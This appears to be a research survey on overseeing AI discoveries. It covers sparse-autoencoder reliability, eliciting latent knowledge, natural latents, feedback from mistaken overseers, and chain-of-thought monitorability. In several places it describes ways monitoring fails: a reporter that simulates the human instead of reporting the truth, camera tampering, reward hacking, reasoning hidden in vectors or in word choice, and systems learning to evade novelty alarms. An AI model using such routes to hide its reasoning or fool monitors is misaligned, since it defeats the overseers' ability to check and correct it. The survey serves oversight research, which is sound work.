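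### Do the directions belong to the network?

To reveal concepts that nobody knew to look for, a dictionary's directions should reflect the network rather than accidents of the autoencoder's training. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of its directions match. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a minimum requirement, since two dictionaries that disagree can't both have recovered the network's true concepts.

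In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders could recover known directions from artificial activations. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 directions, and they used some directions far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions and the best found 43%. The autoencoders found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rare ones. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because a concept people have not noticed may well be one the network seldom uses.

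The researchers then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true directions. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of describing the directions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Use in probes | 0.72 | 0.69 |
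| Targeted editing of the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's concepts. This doesn't mean the trained dictionaries are no better than chance, because one of the comparison versions also had considerable room to learn. Its directions could move as long as each one's cosine with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Within that limit, a direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to its starting point.

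Other 2026 results are more favourable. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared dictionary directions with concepts that people had marked in photographs. The match scores were much lower for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, so the trained dictionaries had learned something real. But this test can only detect concepts that people already have.

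*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence that doesn't depend on human concepts. It found that the directions that recur between runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable directions matter little individually, and they tend to fall within regions that do recur. Two runs can find structure in the same region of the activations but divide it into different directions. On this evidence, an overseer should trust a region that several dictionaries share more than any single direction.

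Developers could also change the network itself. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its autoencoder and keeps the dictionary's directions nearly perpendicular to one another. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the dictionary. This approach helps only if developers adopt it and the model stays as capable.

### Many explanations can fit one network

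Even perfect access to a very small network may not single out one explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test them.

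They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then tried to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tested each match with interventions. If changing a step in the algorithm would flip its answer, changing the matching units should flip the network's answer too. They tested two of 56 candidate algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and together they could be matched to the network's units in 159 different ways.

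Larger networks made the problem worse. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, so a large model trained on many tasks may be less ambiguous. These were toy networks, and nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model.

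Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same network depends on what the explanations are for. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same experiments, and having both misleads nobody. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might only need to support prediction and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, and they argue that there is a single ideal explanation to aim at. But in the toy networks, several explanations remained even after tests on the internal steps.

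The rival explanations become a problem for oversight when they predict different behavior in a hypothetical situation. If one implies that the system will stay within its limits when it loses access to a tool and another implies that it won't, the overseer needs an experiment that can distinguish them. Choosing between them is less urgent if no relevant experiment could do so.

### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

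Algorithmic information theory limits how simple a fully accurate explanation of a network can be, and better tools can't remove that limit. Let f be the function a network computes, and let g be a simpler function offered as an explanation of f. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for some input x. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is a contradiction.

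K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, which can be far smaller than the network. A network with billions of weights could compute the same function as a ten-line program, and that program would then be a perfect explanation. No general procedure can calculate K(f), so people usually can't tell how much simplification is possible.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add performance to the argument. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a system gives answer y to question x. Let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x. Their theorem is:

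−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

|e| is the number of characters in the explanation, L is the largest number of bits that any character needs, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system. If y is the right answer, −log Q(y|x) is small for a good system. The explanation must then be long whenever the answer is complex. Suppose the shortest program for an answer has a million bits and the system gives that answer half the time. At seven bits per character, and ignoring the constant, the explanation needs about 140,000 characters, which is a short book.

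The theorem's bound is weaker for short answers. A program can contain the answer itself, so C(y|x) can't be much greater than the length of y. The bound therefore barely constrains an explanation of one reply to a yes-or-no question. It constrains more when a single explanation must cover many questions, or when the explanation must also account for the network's internal states.

Both theorems concern complete accuracy. Rao's theorem guarantees one error, which might occur on an input that never arises. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they have no result for mostly faithful explanations. They recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing governance on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

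A short statement can also be exactly true of a complex system if it describes only one property. Suppose a network recommends drug doses, and its final step lowers any dose above 10 milligrams to 10. "The dose never exceeds 10 milligrams" is then true for every patient, however complicated the rest of the network is. That may be what a pharmacist most needs to know, even though it doesn't predict the dose. The difficulty with new structure is that somebody has to know which property to ask about.

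### When internal evidence and monitoring come apart

Good evidence from inside a network does not by itself show that people or other models can monitor it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports one case in which monitoring failed despite internal evidence and another in which monitoring worked without an internal explanation.

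In one study, DeepSeek-14B examined code for security flaws in 200 tasks. The researchers fed its written reasoning back to it and trained probes on the resulting activations to detect reasoning steps such as identifying a vulnerability. Given one example with the step and one without, the probes ranked the pair correctly 84–98% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

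An intervention gave somewhat stronger evidence. Removing the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. Removing the vulnerability direction also eliminated the identification step from the model's reasoning in 13 of the 27 cases where that step had appeared. The p-values were 0.051 and 0.034, so the evidence that the direction matters is suggestive but not strong.

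The researchers then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, DeepSeek-14B's reasoning and final answer, and a reference answer, and asked it to judge each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case the jury accepted a claim that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, could make a program overflow its memory. The claim was wrong because every function involved stopped at the same character. Two human judges agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, so people could do the task with some consistency.

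The other case study used 398 multiple-choice questions. When the prompt included a claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option, DeepSeek-14B chose that option 112 times. It had answered 48 of those questions correctly without the claim. In a balanced test of 22 cases, a monitor based on GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether the claim had changed the answer every time. But a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, so the test doesn't show that the written reasoning helped the monitor.

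Li and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the hint had its effect. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's original preference returned:

R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is the margin by which the model favours the right option over the hinted one. If the margin is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after patching, R is 3/6, so patching has restored half the preference. The researchers ran seven tests of this kind. Some places looked promising in an initial scan, but the effect disappeared in stricter tests. The hint's influence may be spread widely through the network, or their methods may have missed a compact mechanism.

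The samples were small, and Li and colleagues expect newer models to be better monitors. But the security case is still a concern for overseeing discoveries, because the jury failed even with a reference answer, and there usually isn't one for a new result.

### Flagging a concept that nobody can name

An overseer may be able to notice that a concept is unfamiliar without understanding it. Software could record which dictionary directions are active while a system does work that people have already examined, then pause the system if a direction without a convincing label later became active for the first time. The novelty filter in the chess study also worked without anybody knowing what the concepts meant. In principle, this method would work even for alien concepts, if there are any.

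A related check looks for a familiar concept that is unexpected in the agent's current task. For example, an agent booking a holiday has no obvious reason to represent biological weapons. The check requires context as well as labels, because an agent screening orders for dangerous materials has a good reason to represent such weapons.

A flag based on active directions will miss whatever the dictionary lacks, and tests by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary may lack most rare concepts. Overseers could also watch the reconstruction error, since an unusually large error may mean something outside the dictionary is active. They would have to compare each error with the normal error for that kind of text, because Engels and colleagues found that some passages are consistently hard to reconstruct.

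New structure can also be a new combination of familiar parts, as AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre was of ordinary moves. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found in toy examples that probes and sparse autoencoders both failed on new combinations of features, while an older method that works out the best weights afresh for each activation succeeded. But flagging every new combination would be impractical. One dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 73,728 directions, which form about 2.7 billion pairs.

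False alarms would be common even for single directions. Suppose 160 directions are active on each token and one activation in 100,000 is unfamiliar. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens would set off 16 alarms. Overseers could sort these by ablation, removing each flagged direction to see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, they can hold back the affected action and study the direction. If it doesn't, the direction is less urgent, though another one may have the same effect.

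Developers would also have to avoid using the alarm as a training signal. A system that loses reward whenever an unfamiliar direction becomes active could learn to do the same work with familiar directions, without triggering the alarm.

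## When can machine concepts be translated well enough for people to judge by them?

Overseers rarely need to understand every concept a machine uses. Someone deciding whether to approve a plan mostly wants to know things they can already put into words, such as whether anybody will get hurt. The machine may have computed the answer using unfamiliar concepts, so the overseer needs a translation and some way to tell whether the translation is right.

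### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault that holds a diamond to explain the problem. An AI operates the vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. Many of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the forecast footage instead. The AI then carries out a sequence whose footage they like.

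The search may eventually find a sequence in which a thief takes the diamond and the camera keeps showing a picture of it. The predictor could forecast that footage only by computing what would happen to the camera, so its calculations must reflect the tampering even though the footage looks perfect. Christiano and colleagues call extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

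The obvious method is to give the predictor a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure, and hope the reporter stays accurate in harder cases. One reporter that would do well in this training is a "direct translator", which finds whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond and converts that into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault.

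A "human simulator" would do just as well in training. It predicts what a person watching the forecast footage would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training cases can't distinguish them. When the thief has tampered with the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Asking a human simulator is therefore no better than looking at the footage. If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

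### Why better answers may not be enough

People could try to train the reporter on cases that an ordinary observer would misjudge. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to fool an observer. The operator knows what they did and can label the case correctly, so a reporter that imitates the observer will score worse. But a reporter could imitate a more thorough person, who checks for every trick that a human operator might think of. That reporter would answer all these cases correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

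AI assistants might first teach people the missing physics, perhaps through methods such as debate. However, assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more computing power to train than the predictor did. For instance, training a program to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does.

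A more speculative method would search directly for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions, then have people adopt it. That model might have no concept of "diamond" or "robber", in which case people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is safe. This problem is called an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or machine uses to describe the world. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the mismatch will be as clean as the one between describing the world as atoms and describing it as solid objects. They worry more about messy differences that have no short description.

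Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable. For a system with enough ability and information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so rewarding correct answers seems a promising way to train honesty.

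The first result is that if an evaluator's training judgements contain mistakes with a learnable pattern, any system that earns the most reward under every change of conditions will give the evaluator's answers, including the mistakes. The second is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator, unless the method favours honest systems over others that perform equally well. The second result shows only that this failure is possible, not how likely it is. It also does not rule out methods that examine how a system arrives at its answers.

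Christiano and colleagues considered several such methods. One penalises reporters for computing time, since a direct translator might just look up the diamond while a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning. But with a large enough predictor, looking up the diamond could take longer than simulating the person.

Another proposal penalises a reporter for waiting for the predictor's later calculations, because the predictor usually computes what happens to the diamond before it computes what the footage will show. A counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet certain that it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is therefore finishes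 sooner, and receives a smaller penalty, than one that checks only whether the diamond is safe.

Comparing answers across similar cases looks more hopeful. If tampering is obvious in one case and hidden in an almost identical one, a reporter that mentions it only in the first looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues want a penalty that works in every imaginable case, and none of those they examined does. A penalty that fails for some imaginary predictor might still work for the predictors people actually build, but only experiments can show whether it does.

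*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with oversight of varying quality, then asking it for the judgement an ideal evaluator would give when the model is used. Nobody can supply ideal judgements during training, so the model has to extrapolate. Its answer might be the truth, or it might be what an unusually careful person would think.

### When a translation must exist

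All these methods assume that the machine's concepts can be translated into human ones. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if a question matched nothing in the system's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of everything they might observe in these two parts. Each explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which is something they infer rather than observe. Call Alice's variable A and Bob's B. Both must satisfy a condition called mediation, which for Alice is:

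P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A)

Once Alice knows A, seeing X₁ gives her no further information about X₂. The other condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice:

A = h₁(X₁) = h₂(X₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are functions, so Alice can work out A from either part alone. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately one. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting those of a distant one.

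Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure that A is a function of B, whichever mediating variable B Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent. If A is a natural latent, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share. B must contain all of that shared information because it mediates between them, so B determines A. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as B, since somebody who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by seeing X₁ again. Alice's guarantee must cover that choice, so A has to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂.

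Real concepts usually meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. The bias, meaning the coin's probability of landing heads, mediates exactly between the batches, but it is only approximately redundant, because each batch reveals it only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias coarsely enough makes the batches nearly always agree on it, but the coarser the rounding, the more the rounded number leaves out of what the batches have in common.

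Wentworth and Lorell work out the numbers for a cruder concept, whether the first batch came up mostly heads. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, somebody who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. Write ε_med for the error in mediation and ε_red for the error in redundancy. The theorem then limits how uncertain somebody who knows the bias can be about "mostly heads":

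uncertainty ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

An agent that thinks in exact biases can nearly always translate them into "mostly heads". The reverse translation fails because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 0.55 as well as one of 0.95. "Mostly heads" isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches of flips. Two natural latents for the same observations would determine each other, at least approximately, which is why *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* describes the bias of a die as a natural thing for agents to communicate about.

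A small average error doesn't guarantee that a translation is good enough for oversight. If a translation is perfect in 99% of cases and no better than a coin flip in the other 1%, its average uncertainty is only 0.01 bits, but that 1% could include every case in which somebody tampered with the camera.

Research on approximate concepts progressed in 2026. An older definition of a natural latent allows the variable to contain random noise, which makes candidates easier to find in data. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) gives a proof, produced with language models and checked by the proof assistant Lean, that every noisy natural latent has a noise-free counterpart whose total error is at most 1,771 times as large. Further proofs soon cut that factor to 96, and numerical tests suggest that the true figure is around 2. If a noisy concept has a total error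 of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 allows its counterpart an error of almost a full bit, which could make a yes-or-no concept useless, while a factor of 2 allows only 0.02 bits.

In the vault example, Alice would be the person asking about the diamond and Bob the predictor. If "the diamond is there" is a natural latent for two of the vault's sensors, the predictor's own variables determine the answer, and a direct translator is possible. But suppose both sensors are cameras and a thief feeds them the same fake picture. Either camera alone then reveals the picture, so the natural latent is what the cameras show, not where the diamond is. A guarantee about the diamond needs an observation that the thief can't fake so easily, such as a jeweller's inspection.

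The requirement that both agents make the same predictions is harder to meet when a machine has discovered something, because the machine may now predict things that people can't. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so it can still apply to parts of the world that people predict well. Even there, it shows only that a translation exists. Somebody still has to find it, and training may produce the human simulator instead.

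### When the learner's own concepts change

A learner that keeps learning may reorganise its concepts after people have built a translator for the old ones. Natural latents give some reason to expect that useful concepts will survive. If the new version makes the same predictions about two parts of the world, and its new variables fully explain the connection between those parts, then the new variables determine the old natural latent. For example, physicists could keep using the concept of temperature after they had explained it by the motion of molecules. But the old concept may have to be calculated differently from the new variables, so people would have to rebuild the translator.

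If a reporter keeps working after training changes what the predictor's variables represent, that may be a bad sign. Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator relies on details of the predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal, so its answers become gibberish after such a change. A human simulator needs only the forecast footage, so its answers remain as plausible as before.

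Overseers could test whether a reporter is honest by altering the predictor's internal variables without altering its footage, which should make an honest reporter stop working. Christiano and colleagues considered rewarding reporters for working with few predictors, but a human simulator could score well on that measure by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers unless it is the expected one. The test is therefore more useful as an occasional check than as part of training.

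### Learning values from mistaken judgements

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept that people will misjudge what a machine has done and try to model the mistakes. In an early experiment they describe, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knows what the viewers believed can count their approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for being in front of it.

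A trajectory τ is one complete run, including the system's actions and the situations they lead to. Its feature vector f(τ) lists how strongly each property that the person cares about is present. The person sees only an observation o, and may misread even that. The believed feature vector b(o) lists how strongly the person thinks each property is present. Finally, w lists how much the person likes or dislikes each property. The true value of a trajectory and the person's score for an observation are both weighted sums:

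value(τ) = f₁(τ)w₁ + f₂(τ)w₂ + …

score(o) = b₁(o)w₁ + b₂(o)w₂ + …

The developer knows f, b and the scores, but not w. Lang and Forré prove that when w could be any list of weights, the scores determine the value of every trajectory if and only if each f(τ) lies in the span of the believed vectors. This means that each f(τ) can be made by multiplying those vectors by numbers and adding the results.

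Suppose an AI proposes changes to a program, and its overseer cares about speed, memory use and how hard the code is to read.

| Change | Faster | Uses less memory | Harder to read | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| New strategy | 1 | 1 | 4 | not yet judged |

After the first two changes, the developer knows that w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2. The weights (1, 2, 0) fit these scores, and so do (3, 4, −2). Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to the weights leaves both scores unchanged, so the feedback can't distinguish between the resulting sets of weights. The new strategy is worth 3 with the first set of weights and −1 with the second, so the developer can't tell whether the overseer would want it.

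The third change only makes the code harder to read, so its score gives w₃ = −2. The only possible weights are then (3, 4, −2). The new strategy's vector equals the first plus the second plus twice the third, so its value is 1 + 2 + 2 × (−2) = −1.

Every feature of the new strategy had already appeared in the first two changes, but the overseer had never judged that combination of amounts. Discoveries are often new in this way, as AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre was. A long record of human feedback may therefore not determine the value of a new strategy, even if it covers each feature many times. The calculation can also show which judgement is missing, and the missing case may be much easier to judge than the discovery. In the example, the overseer only had to look at one unreadable piece of code.

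The method can work despite some human error. Lang and Forré give an example in which an evaluator overlooks a security hole in one piece of code. If the evaluator never notices any security holes, the scores contain no information about how bad they are, and a developer could end up rewarding code that has them. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a hole fixes this, even though the evaluator still overlooks the first one. People therefore need to catch each kind of problem sometimes, but not every instance of it.

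### How much the theorem assumes

The method depends heavily on knowing what the overseer believed. Suppose the overseer in the example actually thought the third change made the code twice as hard to read, so the believed vector was (0, 0, 2). The same three scores then give weights of (2, 3, −1), and the new strategy is worth 1 instead of −1. With three scores and three weights, the data would not reveal the mistake. Extra judgements would help, because a wrong belief model will often fail to fit them all.

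The theorem also assumes that the scores are exact. If the third believed vector had been (1, 0, 1.01), it would still lie just outside the span of the first two, and the theorem would apply. But an error of 0.1 in the third score would shift the estimate of w₃ by 10 and the value of the new strategy by 20. Overseers therefore need judgements of clearly different cases, not just a set that technically satisfies the theorem.

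Value may not be a weighted sum of features either. Two drugs that are each beneficial may be dangerous together. A developer can make value a weighted sum again by adding a feature for the combination. But 100 features have 4,950 pairs, and people would have to judge enough cases to determine the weight of every pair that matters. Prior knowledge can reduce the work. In another example from Lang and Forré, a developer who knows that a child likes scary stories exactly as much as the child dislikes moral lessons can determine four weights with three stories.

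The assumption that the list of features is fixed fits new structure least well. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, nobody judged refrigerants by their effect on the ozone layer. One answer is to list only the outcomes that people ultimately care about, such as health. What people care about hardly changes when somebody discovers a new way to affect it, so the list can stay fixed. But someone still has to determine whether a new refrigerant harms health, and the developer needs that information to fill in f(τ).

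Lang and Forré recognise that nobody can write down a person's true belief model, and they show that a broader model can stand in for it. The broader model "covers" the true one if, for any weights the person might have, some of its own weights match them on the value of every trajectory and the score of every observation. If the broader model also leaves no ambiguity, any of its weights that reproduce the person's scores will give every trajectory its true value. A linear translation from the broader model's features to the person's is enough for covering if it works for both the true and the believed vectors, and nobody has to know what the translation is.

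A broader model is more likely to cover the true one but usually needs more feedback. In the programming example, a broader model might divide "harder to read" into tangled structure and missing comments. It covers the overseer's model because it can give both parts a weight of −2. But it has four weights, so three judgements no longer determine them all unless the developer knows in advance that the overseer minds both parts equally.

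For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model's activations as the features. They find sparse autoencoders encouraging because these are linear translations of this kind, though far less exact than the theorem requires. The covering model may also need a lot of feedback. If the activations of possible trajectories span 4,000 dimensions and nothing else is known about the weights, people must judge at least 4,000 observations.

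The believed vectors would come from a second model that represents each observation as the human evaluator would. This could be the same foundation model instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version. The developer would fit the weights to the second model's activations and then apply them to the first model's. The human simulator was the failure in the vault, but it is useful here because the developer knows that it is a simulation.

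Lang and Forré call the simulated evaluator the most speculative part of the proposal, because an instruction might change what a model writes without changing its internal representation. Suppose a person approves footage of the vault because they did not notice a theft, but the simulated evaluator represents the theft. The fitted weights may then count theft as something the person likes. Before relying on such a model, developers could show people and the simulated evaluator the same cases with planted flaws and check that both miss the same flaws.

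## What must a system write down for people to follow its reasoning?

The AI in the vault kept its knowledge in its own variables, so people needed a translator. Many language models already do part of their reasoning in English. Overseers can read that text, or have another model (a monitor) read it and flag anything suspicious. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this can work partly because the networks' design leaves them nowhere but the text to keep intermediate results when a problem takes enough steps.

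### Written tokens as working memory

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a list of numbers (a vector) for every token. A block computes each vector from those that the block below computed for the same token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up the stack and forward through the text, but not back down. At the top, the network outputs the next token, which then enters at the bottom. A result from the top of the stack can reach the lowest blocks again only through that token.

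If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the calculation has to climb at least one block per step. A network with L blocks can therefore run at most L of them in sequence before it writes something. A longer prompt gives it more vectors to work on side by side, but no more steps in sequence. If it writes n tokens before its answer, the limit rises to:

L × (n + 1)

With 22 blocks, the limit is 22 if the network writes nothing and 22,022 if it writes 1,000 tokens.

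A token also carries very little information compared with a vector. In a network with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, choosing one token conveys at most 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. If the network's vectors have 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each, one vector can hold up to 65,536 bits, as much as about 3,855 tokens. The vector's real capacity is probably much lower, since some of that precision is noise. Later tokens can also draw on earlier vectors directly, so the text isn't the network's whole memory. But information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only through the chosen tokens, at most 17 bits per token, and people can read those tokens.

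The limit applies to steps that must be done one after another, however hard the problem seems to a person. For example, a network might have to track a ball under one of several cups through a list of 100 swaps. If it handled one swap per block, it would get through 22 of them and then have to write down where the ball was. But it could instead merge neighbouring swaps, turning 100 swaps into 50 rearrangements, then 25, and so on. After seven rounds it would have one rearrangement for the whole list and could answer without writing anything. So a learner that discovers a better method may stop writing down steps that people used to read, even if nobody has changed its design.

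Korbak and colleagues claim that today's transformers must use written text as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can understand this text by default. They call the combination the externalized reasoning property. The second claim doesn't follow from the transformer's design, because a model could use familiar words with different meanings. Korbak and colleagues rely instead on models' tendency, learned from training on human writing, to use words as people do. That tendency is probably least reliable when a system has found a concept that human writing has no word for.

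Models sometimes write down reasoning they could do without, which also helps monitors. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But a model can lose this tendency without becoming less capable. Even on hard tasks, a model may write down only harmless parts of its reasoning while the incriminating part stays in its vectors. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning. Deleting a database, for example, can take a single command.

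### Longer reasoning without more text

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same blocks several times before it outputs a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 blocks twice, so it runs 44 blocks in sequence but stores the weights of only 22. Another small model, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking, runs 48 blocks four times.

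| Network | Longest sequence with no text | After 1 token | After 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 blocks, run once | 22 | 44 | 22,022 |
| 22 blocks, run twice | 44 | 88 | 44,044 |
| 48 blocks, run four times | 192 | 384 | 192,192 |

Running a model's blocks a second time adds as many sequential steps as writing one more token. A looped model with a fixed number of loops will therefore still have to write out intermediate steps if a problem is long enough. This limit is less reassuring if the operator can choose the number of loops. Raschka describes a research model with two opening blocks, four repeated blocks and two closing blocks. At 64 loops, it runs 260 blocks in sequence before writing a token. Looping can also save training compute, which gives developers a reason to use it regardless of how it affects the written reasoning.

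Latent reasoning removes the limit on how many blocks a network can run in sequence without writing anything. The network feeds its final vector back into its first block as the next input, instead of choosing a token. After doing this 1,000 times, a network with 22 blocks could have run 22,022 blocks in sequence. It would still have a working memory, but people couldn't read it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that nobody has confirmed that any leading model reasons this way.

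Some designs combine both channels, such as the "full-bandwidth" transformer of August 2026, which writes tokens and passes its final vector along with each one. Raschka reports that a version with a billion weights wrote shorter reasoning on maths problems without losing accuracy. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions, so the effect may depend as much on training as on design.

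Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary blocks would also fit Pachocki's statement.

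If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra can't run many more steps than GPT-4 could without writing, but it gets much more done in them. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on competition maths problems without letting them write any reasoning. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's result may be inflated because it may have seen some of the problems in training. Better methods, like merging the swaps, may explain more of the gain than extra depth does.

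### Five conditions for a useful text

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions and propose a measurement for each. A failure early in the chain tends to undermine all the later conditions, so they advise looking for the earliest condition that fails.

People can follow a model's reasoning only if the model writes it down and needs to do so for complex reasoning. This would stop being true if models moved to latent reasoning or got better at solving hard problems without writing. Nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model needed it, so Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the raw text and the relevant details of the model's design. Summaries are a poor substitute for the raw text. When the UK institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

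People also have to be able to read the text. Models can drift into a compressed shorthand, and OpenAI has already published one incident report with plain-language translations beside its agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest having a language model, calibrated against human ratings, score readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). The UK institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases. It expects that some of these would make sense to a reader with more context. When a system is making discoveries, a low readability score wouldn't show whether an odd phrase is a careless abbreviation or the system's only name for a new concept.

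A readable text can still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match the computation behind the answer. The model may settle on an answer and then compose reasons for it. It may need the extra tokens because they give it more vectors to compute with, while the words reveal nothing about what it computes. Or it may hide a message in its choice of words. Researchers have a different test for each of these failures:

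- They add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- They alter or delete part of the text and see whether the answer suffers.
- They reword the text without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying something that readers couldn't see.

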